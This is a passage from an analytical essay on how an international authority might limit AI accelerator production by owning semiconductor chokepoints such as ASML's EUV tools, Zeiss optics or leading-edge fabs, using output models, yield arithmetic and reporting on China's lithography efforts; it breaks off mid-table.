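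Chip plants are hard to copy largely because of what their staff and suppliers know. A state can buy most kinds of machine, but it also needs people who know how to set each one, in what order to run hundreds of steps, and what has probably gone wrong when a batch of wafers fails. Suppliers spend years adjusting their chemicals and spare parts to a particular customer's process. SMIC's record suggests how much this know-how matters. It needs more than twice as long as TSMC to turn a wafer into finished accelerators on similar processes, and Tom's Hardware reports that it gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer. Export controls on tools and parts may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

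The same know-how makes handover difficult. If the authority took over a fab and the engineers left, it would have the machines but would otherwise be in much the same position as an outsider trying to copy the plant. The best chokepoints therefore tend to be the hardest to take over. Handover is easiest if the company keeps operating with the same staff and supply contracts. Companies are often sold this way, but the authority would still have to persuade the engineers to stay on under an international body and get the consent of the governments concerned.

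A stage that is hard to hand over is not always hard to copy. Server assembly is spread over so many factories that taking it over would be tedious, yet another state could easily copy it. The authority would want a stage that is easy to hand over and hard to copy, and it could come close where something other than skill prevents copying. SMIC has capable engineers but cannot buy EUV tools, and it would still be unable to if TSMC's fabs changed owners. An authority that controlled the tools could therefore protect a fab it also owned from being copied.

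The owner's behaviour partly determines how hard outside states try to replicate a stage. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by doing more research and development at home. They argue that a dominant power can keep others dependent by credibly limiting what it demands of them, for example by submitting to international rules. An authority that supplied outsiders on published terms might likewise slow replication, though it would not satisfy a government that wanted accelerators without any terms.

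### A model of output

The yearly output of accelerators depends on whichever stage can support the fewest:

Q = min (K_i / a_i)

Here Q is the number of accelerators made in a year, K_i is the yearly capacity at stage i, and a_i is how much of that capacity one accelerator uses, including defective parts. If an accelerator needs two working dies and half of all dies are defective, then a_i for logic dies is four. All the accelerators have the same given performance, so a bypass that produces weaker parts raises a_i.

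The authority would gain little by charging more, because output depends on quantities. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a small rise of x% in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ times x%. If an input that makes up 1% of an accelerator's cost doubled in price, the accelerator would cost only about 1% more. But if nobody can get that input, output stops, whatever buyers are willing to pay.

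To show how ownership affects a state outside the authority, the formula has to use the capacity available to that state, including imports. This example uses invented, round numbers. One accelerator uses 2 logic dies, 8 HBM stacks and 1 place on a packaging line. The state can get 2,000,000 dies, 2,400,000 stacks and 600,000 packaging places a year, partly from foreign plants. The table shows how many accelerators each stage would allow.

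| Case (invented numbers) | Logic dies | HBM | Packaging | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the authority acts | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Authority withholds 200,000 packaging places | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| Authority withholds 1,600,000 HBM stacks | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| Authority withholds leading-edge dies; state uses 4 older dies per accelerator | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
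| Authority withholds leading-edge dies; state needs 10 older dies per accelerator | 200,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 |

Before the authority acts, HBM is the scarcest stage and limits the state's output to 300,000 chips. The state has no spare HBM, so withholding two-thirds of it would cut output by two-thirds. Withholding a third of the state's packaging would not reduce output, because the state has more packaging than it can use. Output would fall only if the authority withheld over half of the packaging.

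In the last two cases the authority owns the leading-edge fabs and stops supplying dies. The state turns to its own older fabs, which can also make 2,000,000 dies a year, but worse ones. If an accelerator needs 4 of these dies instead of 2 leading-edge ones, the state uses much more silicon but its output doesn't fall. If the older process is so much worse that an accelerator needs 10, the logic die becomes the scarcest part and output falls by a third. Owning a stage therefore restrains an outside state only if that stage is the state's scarcest after the authority has withheld what it can and the state has found its best bypass. A stage that is a chokepoint for the world as a whole can fail this test for a particular country.

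Huawei's supply in 2026 looks much like this example. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity would stop being the bottleneck. In its baseline scenario, Huawei's accelerators would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC could make at least 45,000 on its advanced processes by the end of 2025. HBM was the scarce part. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, but that there will be enough Chinese-made HBM for only about 240,000 of them. Another 750,000 will use the slower memory, 430,000 will use HBM that came from an old stock of Samsung parts or was smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 will use other smuggled HBM.

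An estimate that counted only Chinese HBM would have been six times too low. The HBM shortage still reduces computing power, because the workaround produces weaker chips. Counting all these sources, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, though weaker logic dies also account for part of that gap.

The scarcest stage can also change. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times to 11 times between 2026 and 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand. Over the same period, NVIDIA's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. By 2028, memory would limit Huawei less and its weaker logic dies would limit it more. When choosing a stage, an authority should therefore consider what outside states will lack in several years, which is much harder to know than what they lack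 now.

### How long existing machines keep producing

Some stages make accelerators or parts of them, and others make the machines that do so. An authority that owns a toolmaker can refuse to sell new tools, but fabs keep the installed base, the machines already delivered. If a fraction d of these machines retires each year and nobody replaces them, the capacity left after t years is

K(1 − d)^t

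Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the installed base can support 1,000,000 accelerators a year when the last tool is sold, and that 10% of what remains retires each year. Capacity falls to 900,000 after one year and about 590,000 after five, and it drops below half during the seventh. Over the first five years the fabs would still make about 4.1 million accelerators, compared with 5 million at constant capacity. If the decline continued at the same rate, they would make 10 million in all (K/d), equal to ten years of production at the original capacity.

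Comparing with steady capacity slightly understates the control held by the toolmaker's owner, because the industry has been growing. If capacity would otherwise have grown by 20% a year, it would have reached almost 2.5 million after five years, and the remaining 590,000 is less than a quarter of that. Refusing to sell tools stops growth right away but shrinks existing output slowly.

If the authority owned the plants instead, it could stop all 1,000,000 at once, except for chips already past its stage. The difference matters most when an outside state is trying to replicate the stage. Suppose the state needs eight years to develop its own tools. The old tools would still provide 43% of the original capacity by then, so the authority's refusal would have cut production by at most 57%. If the authority had owned all the plants and closed them, the state would have gone without accelerators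 until it could build its own plants.

The retirement rate d depends partly on what fabs and toolmakers choose to do. Fabs that cannot buy new tools will repair old ones for longer and take parts from broken machines, which lowers d. A toolmaker can raise d by refusing to service its machines as well as refusing to sell new ones. Fabs that expect a takeover will order tools early and start with a higher K. Fishman argues that governments that tighten sanctions step by step likewise give the target time to adapt.

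Accelerators are another installed base, and they keep running after production ends. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years, while the equipment that makes them could produce chips for many years. Their draft treaty therefore lets members sell AI chips to each other by default, but requires its governing council to approve every sale of chipmaking equipment.

### Why raw materials and chip design drop out

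A raw material would be the closest parallel to the uranium mine, but silicon, the main one, is as easy to find as the "clay or iron" of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Companies smelt it from ordinary quartz. China makes 87% of the world's silicon metal, according to Akimitsu, but it owes this to its smelters, not its geology. He also finds that refineries are more concentrated than deposits for every other mineral with reserve figures. Another state could build refineries if it were willing to pay for them.

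Gallium is the most extreme case in Akimitsu's data. China produces about 99% of the raw metal. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, and prices outside China rose sharply. But gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores, which many countries have, and some production outside China continued until a few years ago. It is also used mainly in the radio, power and optical components around an accelerator, whose logic die is made of silicon.

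High-purity quartz is a more plausible exception, because its supply is concentrated by geology. Wafer makers grow silicon crystals from a melt held in crucibles of very pure quartz, and most of that quartz comes from mines around one town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. The mines closed when Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks and chip production continued. Manufacturers can also purify quartz from elsewhere or make it synthetically, at a higher cost. Even a complete monopoly would be a poor way to control AI chips, because the crucibles are used to make nearly all silicon chips and most solar panels, and a mine owner could not tell which quartz would be used to make accelerators.

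Further along the chain, few firms can make certain materials, such as the light-sensitive films for EUV lithography, which come mostly from Japan. These are manufactured products, and the difficulty is again know-how. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) includes silicon wafers among the inputs that governments could restrict. Such restrictions could add to the authority's power over a fab, but a supplier of films or blank wafers could not single out accelerators.

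Chip design is harder to dismiss, because NVIDIA has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and Fishman counts that as a true chokepoint. It may be one for an American government that wants to deny China the best accelerators for a few years, but not for an authority that wants to limit how many accelerators exist. A fab can use the same design files to make a thousand chips or ten million, and anyone who steals a copy can use it too, if they have a fab able to make the chip. In the model, a design doesn't limit a state's output once the state has it.

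Good designs take skill and specialised software, but by Akimitsu's figures the three largest suppliers of that software hold only 74% of the market. Copies already installed abroad would also keep working for some time. Huawei has adapted its own designs to what it can get. Its Ascend 950 uses two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of two of about 665, probably because small dies are less likely to contain a defect. If NVIDIA stopped selling, TSMC could use the same wafers to make chips designed by NVIDIA's rivals.

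## Owning the makers of EUV lithography tools

Unlike a chip design, an EUV tool can't be copied by stealing a file. ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes every EUV tool, so an authority that chose this stage would need to buy only one firm. It could then decide which leading-edge fabs expand. It would have less say over the roughly 300 EUV tools that ASML has already delivered, and chipmakers can print fairly advanced chips without EUV.

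### How an EUV tool works

The finest detail a lithography tool can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its optics. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025, gives the rule, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ covers other ways of sharpening the image. The table compares three kinds of ASML tool at a k₁ of 0.3, close to the practical minimum.

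| Tool | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 275–330 |
| Standard EUV (NXE:3800E) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 220 |
| High-NA EUV (EXE:5200B) | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 175 |

An immersion tool keeps a thin layer of water between its lens and the wafer. The water raises the numerical aperture, but not nearly enough to make up for a wavelength 14 times as long as EUV's.

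EUV light is hard to work with because air and glass both absorb it, so the tool makes it in a vacuum. A nozzle fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a second, much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light in all directions, and a curved mirror collects part of it.

Mirrors guide the light through the rest of the machine because lenses would absorb it. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors. The mask is also a mirror, with its pattern at several times the final size. Other mirrors then shrink the image and focus it on the wafer, which lies on a stage that moves in step with the mask. When the light has swept across one field, the stage moves on to the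 next. At 220 wafers an hour, the tool prints about six fields a second, each within a few nanometres of its intended position.

Nikon and Canon of Japan once dominated lithography but never brought an EUV tool to market. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that even ASML took decades and relied on partners for the optics and light source. ASML's customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in the company in 2012 and contributed to its research budget. ASML introduced its present EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. A second company would have had to spend as much, with no assurance that a market of about five customers would support it.

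### Who has the tools and what they print

ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV tools in 2025, four of them high-NA, up from 44 in 2024, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. By the figures in Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, the 2025 tools brought in €11.6 billion, or about €240 million each. ASML's yearly figures since 2018 add up to about 300 EUV tools. Nearly all are in the fabs of TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron.

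Demand is well ahead of supply. ASML took €13.2 billion of orders for all its products in the last quarter of 2025, more than twice the previous quarter's total, and ended the year with a backlog of more than a year's sales (ASML, 2026). An authority that took over the company would inherit this backlog, so it could favour or delay particular fabs' orders before refusing any outright.

Logic fabs adopted EUV first and use it for more layers than memory makers do. HBM consists of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. DRAM makers print only some of its finest layers with EUV, but the share is growing. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, attributed DRAM's "particularly remarkable" adoption of EUV in 2025 to a lower cost per exposure. The Korea Herald reports that Samsung ordered about 20 EUV tools for one new fab, and that SK Hynix committed 11.9 trillion won (nearly $9 billion)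 to EUV tools. Both companies are expected to use them for AI memory, among other products.

HBM can still be made without EUV, however. Micron does not use EUV to make the memory dies in its HBM4. An authority that withheld EUV tools would leave memory makers with higher costs and less dense chips, but would not stop them from making HBM. It would have much more control over the production of logic dies.

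### Growth in capacity and the tools already delivered

Buying ASML would give the authority influence over more fabs than any other purchase. TSMC in Taiwan and Arizona, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States all need ASML's tools to expand leading-edge production, and they will need the high-NA version for some of their next processes. ASML expects that version to enter high-volume manufacturing in 2027. The company also sells upgrades for tools it has delivered. In 2025 it upgraded some older machines to the standard of the NXE:3800E, which exposes 37% more wafers an hour than the model before it. To freeze capacity, the authority would have to withhold these upgrades as well as new tools.

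Yet freezing EUV capacity would be a poor way to freeze the supply of accelerators, because they need so little of it. Suppose one tool exposes 220 wafers an hour, but only half the time. It would make about 960,000 exposures a year. If a 3-nanometre wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, the tool could serve 48,000 wafers a year. If each wafer holds 65 Rubin dies, 60% of them work, and each Rubin uses two, that is enough for more than 900,000 Rubins.

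The running time, number of exposures and yield here are rough guesses, and an AI server also needs memory, processors and networking chips. But even if the true figure were only a fifth as high, 100 tools could print the logic dies for nearly 19 million Rubins a year, which is probably more than NVIDIA can sell. The world has about 300 tools, and most of them print chips for phones, personal computers and other products. If the authority stopped selling tools, fabs could still increase their output of accelerators by making fewer phone chips, and they probably would, because AI companies can pay more. Phone buyers would probably feel the shortage first.

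The tools also last a long time. ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. If the average tool is 12 years old, about 0.4% are lost each year, far less than the 10% in the previous section's invented example. Most of these systems are much simpler than an EUV tool, so EUV tools may not last as long. Still, an authority could not rely on existing tools wearing out as long as someone maintained them.

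ASML usually services its own tools. Service and upgrades earned it €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. Older tools depend heavily on this work. Nearly all of ASML's PAS 5500 tools, which date from the early 1990s, still run, but about ten years ago the company had to start a programme to keep them going until at least 2035. Their electronics were obsolete, suppliers were ending support, and the engineers who knew the machines were retiring.

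It is uncertain how quickly the installed base would shrink without service and spare parts. In a 2026 paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres write that immersion DUV tools need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site in China. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields at Chinese fabs would start to degrade after 12 to 18 months, but gives no source. No government has yet cut off service to a whole fleet of tools, so both figures are weak evidence of what would happen.

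If service stopped, EUV tools would probably lose output sooner than DUV tools. Tin from the droplets that produce the light gets onto the mirror that collects it. A flow of hydrogen removes much of the tin, but the mirror eventually has to be replaced. Fabs can buy this mirror, and most of the other special parts, only from the toolmaker. An EUV fleet without service would likely lose noticeable output within months and much of its output within a year or two, though fabs could stock parts beforehand.

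Disabling the tools through software could stop production faster still. In May 2024 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that ASML could disable TSMC's EUV tools remotely if China invaded Taiwan. If this is right, ASML's owner could stop existing production almost at once. A government that expected a shutdown might first disconnect the machines from outside networks. It could then keep them running until a breakdown that its own engineers could not fix.

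Withdrawing service or disabling a tool stops everything the tool prints, including phone chips, so threatening to do so might be more useful. The authority could service tools only at fabs that accept a limit on AI dies, and the fabs' dependence on that service would give them a strong reason to comply. ASML's tools record a good deal about each exposure because its software uses measurements to correct the next one. To check compliance, the authority might use these records to learn how many wafers a fab exposed and with which masks, though fabs guard such data closely and would resist sharing it.

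### Printing advanced chips without EUV

The table's 43 nanometres is the limit for a single exposure. Chipmakers can print finer lines with multi-patterning, which builds up one layer of the chip in several passes. In the simplest version, they split the pattern between two masks, print and etch every second line, then coat the wafer again and print the missing lines in the gaps. In another version, they print one set of lines, cover them with a thin film and etch away everything except the film on the lines' sides, which leaves two lines for each one printed. They can repeat either method to make the lines finer still.

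Each extra pass adds steps and chances of a defect, and its lines have to align with the previous set to within a few nanometres. If they are slightly off, two wires may touch, which makes the chip fail. With EUV, the fab can often print the same layer in one exposure.

SMIC produced and sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without an EUV tool, and has been developing a 5-nanometre process. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, a 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of the most critical ones take two to four passes with DUV. They estimate that Chinese fabs need one and a half to two times as many hours of immersion scanning per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They cite press reports that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of the dies work.

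If the extra cost is per wafer, and 80% of TSMC's dies work, each working die from SMIC costs nearly six times as much. A phone maker could hardly compete at that cost. The extra cost matters much less for AI chips, because the logic die is a small part of their price. If a wafer cost $20,000 and only 13 of its 65 dies worked, each working die would cost about $1,500, while a top accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars. An industry official told The Korea Herald that the economics of repeated exposures "simply don't work". That may be true for a company, but it may not be for a government willing to subsidise AI chips.

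Output per tool is the more serious limit, but China has many tools. ASML sold 129 immersion DUV systems in 2024, and Fedasiuk and Torres attribute about 90 of them to Chinese buyers. They calculate that each could make up to 2.4 million passes a year, so one year's purchases could support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the tools never stop and make no other chips, and it leaves out the other machines a fab needs. Fedasiuk and Torres also argue for tighter controls, so they have reason to stress what China can do with the tools it has. But their estimate is so far above what Huawei needs that lithography would not be Huawei's main constraint even if the estimate were ten times too high.

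The limit of multi-patterning is less certain. The Korea Herald reports that Chinese firms claim capabilities near 3 nanometres, but that most of their advanced production remains around 7. The executive director of South Korea's semiconductor industry association calls EUV "effectively indispensable" below 7 nanometres. SMIC's 5-nanometre work suggests that this boundary is slightly too high, but each further step requires more passes and causes more defects. A state without EUV would fall further behind in performance each time the leading fabs moved to a new process.

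The authority could counter this bypass if it owned all of ASML, not just the EUV business. ASML ships 90% of immersion DUV tools and Nikon makes most of the rest, according to the American Enterprise Institute. TRT World's *Netherlands is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines* reports that the Netherlands has required licences for some of these tools since September 2023 and added two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, a year later. Chinese firms bought tools before the restrictions were extended. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC alone have stockpiled enough DUV tools for three years of expansion, according to IO+.

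Chinese fabs have also been getting more out of old tools. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that they upgrade DUV machines with parts and services from the grey market. An authority that withheld official upgrades would not stop all of these upgrades.

### Chinese lithography tools

China has been trying for years to build lithography tools of its own, and the evidence about its progress is fragmentary.

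Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Korea Herald reported that the team took apart and copied older ASML equipment, and that the project aims for mass production by 2028. Ahn thinks a single demonstration is possible but a tool for high-volume manufacturing is unlikely within ten years. He says the optics are one of the biggest hurdles, and that masks, light-sensitive films and the control of stray particles all have to work together with the tool.

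ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long this takes. It delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006 and its first system for volume production in 2018. If China took the same twelve years from a 2025 prototype, it would reach volume production in 2037. Followers often move faster, because they know the method works and can hire people who have done it before. But ASML could buy from the best suppliers anywhere, which a Chinese firm cannot. The early or middle 2030s seems more likely than 2028, though confident forecasts of this kind have a poor record, as Groves's estimate for the Soviet bomb showed.

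In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, presented a prototype of an EUV light source. The company claims that 90% of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial product in three to five years, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). The source's power is 15 watts, according to a headline in Bits&Chips. ASML needed about 250 watts for its first production tools and has since gone well beyond that. Exposures take longer with less light, so a tool with a 15-watt source would be very slow even if the rest of the machine existed.

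Two Korean experts told Jo that politics and money may explain the publicity. Ahn thinks China wants to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless and should be lifted. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and attract funding. Both experts come from a country whose chipmakers would lose from Chinese success, but the light source's low power supports their scepticism.

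China's progress on immersion DUV is more relevant to the next few years. Press reports in July 2026 described state-backed Chinese tools, with 5 planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Twenty is about 15% of the 131 immersion systems ASML shipped in 2025, and the Chinese tools would probably be slower and less precise at first. Ahn said in October that he had yet to hear of a Chinese DUV tool of this general type in mass production, years after the first announcements. But if the 2027 plan succeeds, China will have a supply of new tools that no owner of ASML can stop. Twenty a year would not replace the fleet China has bought, but could keep that fleet growing.

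Theft or smuggling would be another way to get an EUV tool. Bloomberg reported, according to IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026), that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's management in June 2026 that Washington feared one had reached China. ASML answered that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China. It added that its most advanced systems weigh 180 tonnes and are about as big as a school bus. The US government has not published any evidence.

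Liu (2026) recounts in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* that some in the industry ridiculed the suspicion. A buyer would have to load the machine into several large cargo planes, install and calibrate it, and keep it running without ASML's support. By the earlier estimate, even one working tool could print the dies for hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year, so a single loss would be worth worrying about. It would also be easy to notice, because an authority that owned ASML would have to track only a few hundred huge machines, which is much easier than tracking uranium ore.

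### Whether restrictions speed up Chinese rivals

A bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, has made the owner's choices about sales and service a current political issue. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China, including immersion DUV tools. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their products, on the grounds that they contain American technology.

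ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the act would speed up China's development of competing tools (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a strong interest in saying so. It expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from a third in 2025, and Dassen has estimated that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15% and operating income by 16 to 17%. But his claim is plausible, because Chinese fabs have little reason to put up with worse tools as long as they can buy ASML's. Once they can't, a Chinese toolmaker gains customers, income and daily feedback from engineers on what is wrong with its machines. Clayton and colleagues' finding that Chinese firms did more research after American chip controls is consistent with this.

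Fedasiuk and Torres would reply that China is stockpiling tools and pursuing self-sufficiency whatever ASML is allowed to sell, while every machine sold adds to its output right away. China did start its EUV project under a ban on EUV imports, which fits Dassen's account. But it also worked on immersion DUV tools while it was free to buy many of ASML's, which suggests that access does not end the effort. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to judge tools by what they can do, refuse exports to China by default, and stop servicing capable machines already in China.

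The two sides differ mostly in the time horizon they consider. If restrictions bring a good Chinese tool forward from, say, 2035 to 2032, they may still be worthwhile for a government that cares about the next five years. An authority meant to last for decades would have more to lose, because its control over this stage would weaken as soon as the rival tool was ready. It might do better to withhold only EUV tools and keep selling DUV tools to everyone on known conditions, which would leave Chinese toolmakers with fewer customers. It would be accepting the bypass in order to delay replication.

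### Taking over ASML

The dispute over the MATCH Act also gives some idea of how the Netherlands would respond if asked to hand over its most important company. The Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable" and told Politico that each state is responsible for its own export controls. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. The article also quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

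These objections are to an American law, and would not apply in the same way to a treaty that the Netherlands had helped to write. The EU has chosen to control the technology itself, extending its licensing list in November 2026 to four types of EUV-related equipment, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update*. But a government that objects so strongly to losing its say over licences would ask for a great deal in return for giving up the company itself.

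The authority would take over ASML, a business with more than 44,000 employees at over 60 locations, a research budget of €4.7 billion and 5,100 suppliers. An EUV tool has more than 100,000 parts. Among the German suppliers, Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the lasers that strike the tin. ASML also owns Cymer, the Californian company that developed the light source, so American law covers parts of the work. The United States could use that law to stop the authority's exports unless it had joined the arrangement or at least agreed not to interfere.

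Keeping the staff would matter even more here than in most handovers. Former ASML engineers helped build the Chinese prototype, so if staff left after an unpopular takeover, the authority would lose their skills and an outside state might gain them.

Outside states could also pressure ASML's suppliers. On 24 July 2026 China's commerce ministry put 14 European organisations on its export control list, banning sales to them of goods with both civilian and military uses (Uznańska 2026, *China hits Europe’s defence industry*). One was Sindlhauser Materials, a German coatings firm in ASML's supply chain. Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*, citing Bloomberg, says Sindlhauser gets almost all its rare earths and critical minerals from China and could go out of business within months. By October the EU was discussing a swap in which it would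 lift its sanctions on one Chinese firm.

The restriction is well supported, but its purpose is less clear. China cited the firms' alleged dealings with Taiwan, and the listing followed EU sanctions on Chinese companies over Russia. Unnamed officials believe Beijing had studied Western supply chains and picked Sindlhauser to put pressure on ASML. There is no report that ASML has had to stop making tools. When China announced wider controls on rare earths in October 2025, Dassen said the supply chain had materials for "the next couple of months", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. China later suspended those controls for a year. An authority that refused tools to China would have to expect such measures, and would need larger stocks and other sources of supply before it started.

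### Owning only Zeiss's mirrors

Because ASML has so much to run, the authority might prefer to own one supplier that ASML can't do without. The best candidate is the part of Zeiss's semiconductor business that makes EUV optics. Every EUV tool needs a set of Zeiss's mirrors, and no other company can make them to the same standard. ASML owns just under a quarter of the semiconductor business, but Zeiss controls it.

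If the authority stopped delivering mirrors, ASML could finish only the EUV tools for which it already had optics. Growth in EUV capacity would end nearly as soon as if the authority owned ASML. The authority could also supply mirrors on condition that ASML sell the tools only to approved fabs, which would give it some control over where they went without having to run the rest of ASML. It would mainly have to persuade the German government, although the Dutch government would quickly see what the purchase meant for ASML. The optics are among the hardest parts for China to copy, so the authority would also be guarding some of the most important know-how.

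An authority that bought Zeiss's EUV mirror business instead of ASML would have less control over the tools already delivered, because ASML would still provide the software, the service and most of the spare parts. It also could not control the use of DUV tools to get around EUV unless it bought the business that makes lenses for ASML's DUV tools. The mirror business would be the better purchase for an authority that only wants to stop the growth of EUV capacity. But stopping that growth would do little to limit the supply of accelerators for years, because fabs could make far more of them with the tools they have. An authority that wanted quicker results from owning this stage would need ASML's service business.

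## Owning the leading-edge chip fabs

An authority that owned the leading-edge fabs could decide which chips they print, whereas owning ASML would let it decide how many tools each fab gets. It could stop printing AI dies while continuing to make phone chips. It would also become the main supplier of advanced chips for almost every purpose, and it would have to keep operating factories that are among the hardest in the world to run.

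### What a fab's owner knows and decides

TSMC is a foundry, so it only makes chips that other firms design. According to American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis*, customers use TSMC's design kit at their own cost and risk. The fab's owner can accept or refuse a customer's finished design files, and if it accepts them, it decides how many wafers of that design to start each month. At the end of the line, machines test every die, so the owner knows how many the fab has made and how many work.

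The files also show what kind of chip it is. An AI die is usually close to the largest size a lithography tool can expose. Repeated copies of the same calculating circuits fill most of it, and it has connections for HBM along its edges. A phone chip is around 100 square millimetres and has no HBM connections. A US rule of January 2025 used a simpler test, which required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was an AI accelerator unless an approved designer or packaging firm vouched for it, for example by showing that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors (Rubin has 336 billion). Some chips are harder to classify, such as graphics chips for games or accelerators split into many small dies.

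A fab's owner can be wrong about who will get the dies. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die in one of Huawei's accelerators. TSMC had been making a matching die for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied dealing with Huawei, but its orders are the most likely source of most of Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies. The design files must have shown that the die was for AI, so the failure was in checking the customer. An authority would face the same front companies, though it would have less to gain from overlooking them.

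TSMC already tries to find out where its chips go. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company checks the progress of AI data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure that its chips won't sit in storage. It also sees its customers' product plans for several years ahead. Wei treats their forecasts with some caution, saying that every customer tells him the truth but "all the truth together is not a truth". An authority that owned TSMC would have this information about what AI companies intend to build long before the accelerators exist.

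### From wafers to accelerators

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the institute's estimates of chip components, links wafers to accelerators with a formula that can be rearranged as follows:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

Die yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of finished packages that work. The table applies the formula to 10,000 wafers of Rubin dies.

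| Step | Figure | Where the figure comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 | Chosen for the example | 10,000 wafers |
| Dies per wafer | 62 | Calculated from an estimated die size of 800 mm² | 620,000 dies |
| Die yield | 60% | Assumed | 372,000 working dies |
| Dies per accelerator | 2 | Published design | 186,000 sets |
| Packaging yield | 95% | Assumed | about 177,000 Rubins |

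The earlier figure of 65 dies counted the whole wafer, while Epoch AI excludes a 3-millimetre rim. Neither TSMC nor NVIDIA publishes Rubin's yield. Epoch AI gives a range of 50 to 85% for advanced processes, which would mean 147,000 to 250,000 Rubins. An outsider who knew the exact number of wafers would still be unsure of the number of accelerators by a factor of 1.7, but the fab's owner would know it almost exactly. At Epoch AI's estimate of $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, the logic in each finished Rubin costs about $1,100.

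The simplest model of how yield falls as dies get larger is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. A 60% yield on an 8-square-centimetre die implies a D of about 0.064. On the same line, 94% of phone dies of 1 square centimetre would work.

Designers also add spare circuits so that they can still sell a die with a small defect. Whether a die "works" is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and the authority would have to monitor the dies it rejects. If staff passed off 5% of the good dies in the example as defective, they could divert 18,600 dies, enough for about 9,000 Rubins. Destroying rejects in front of inspectors would make this much harder.

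### Who prints AI dies, and how much capacity they need

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85 to 95% of the world's capacity for making chips at 5 nanometres and below. TSMC makes the dies for the leading accelerators of NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon. Samsung and Intel have nearly all the rest, but there is no reliable public figure for how many AI dies each makes.

| Company | Main sites of its most advanced production | Role in AI logic |
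|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Tainan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan; Phoenix, United States | Nearly all accelerators made outside China |
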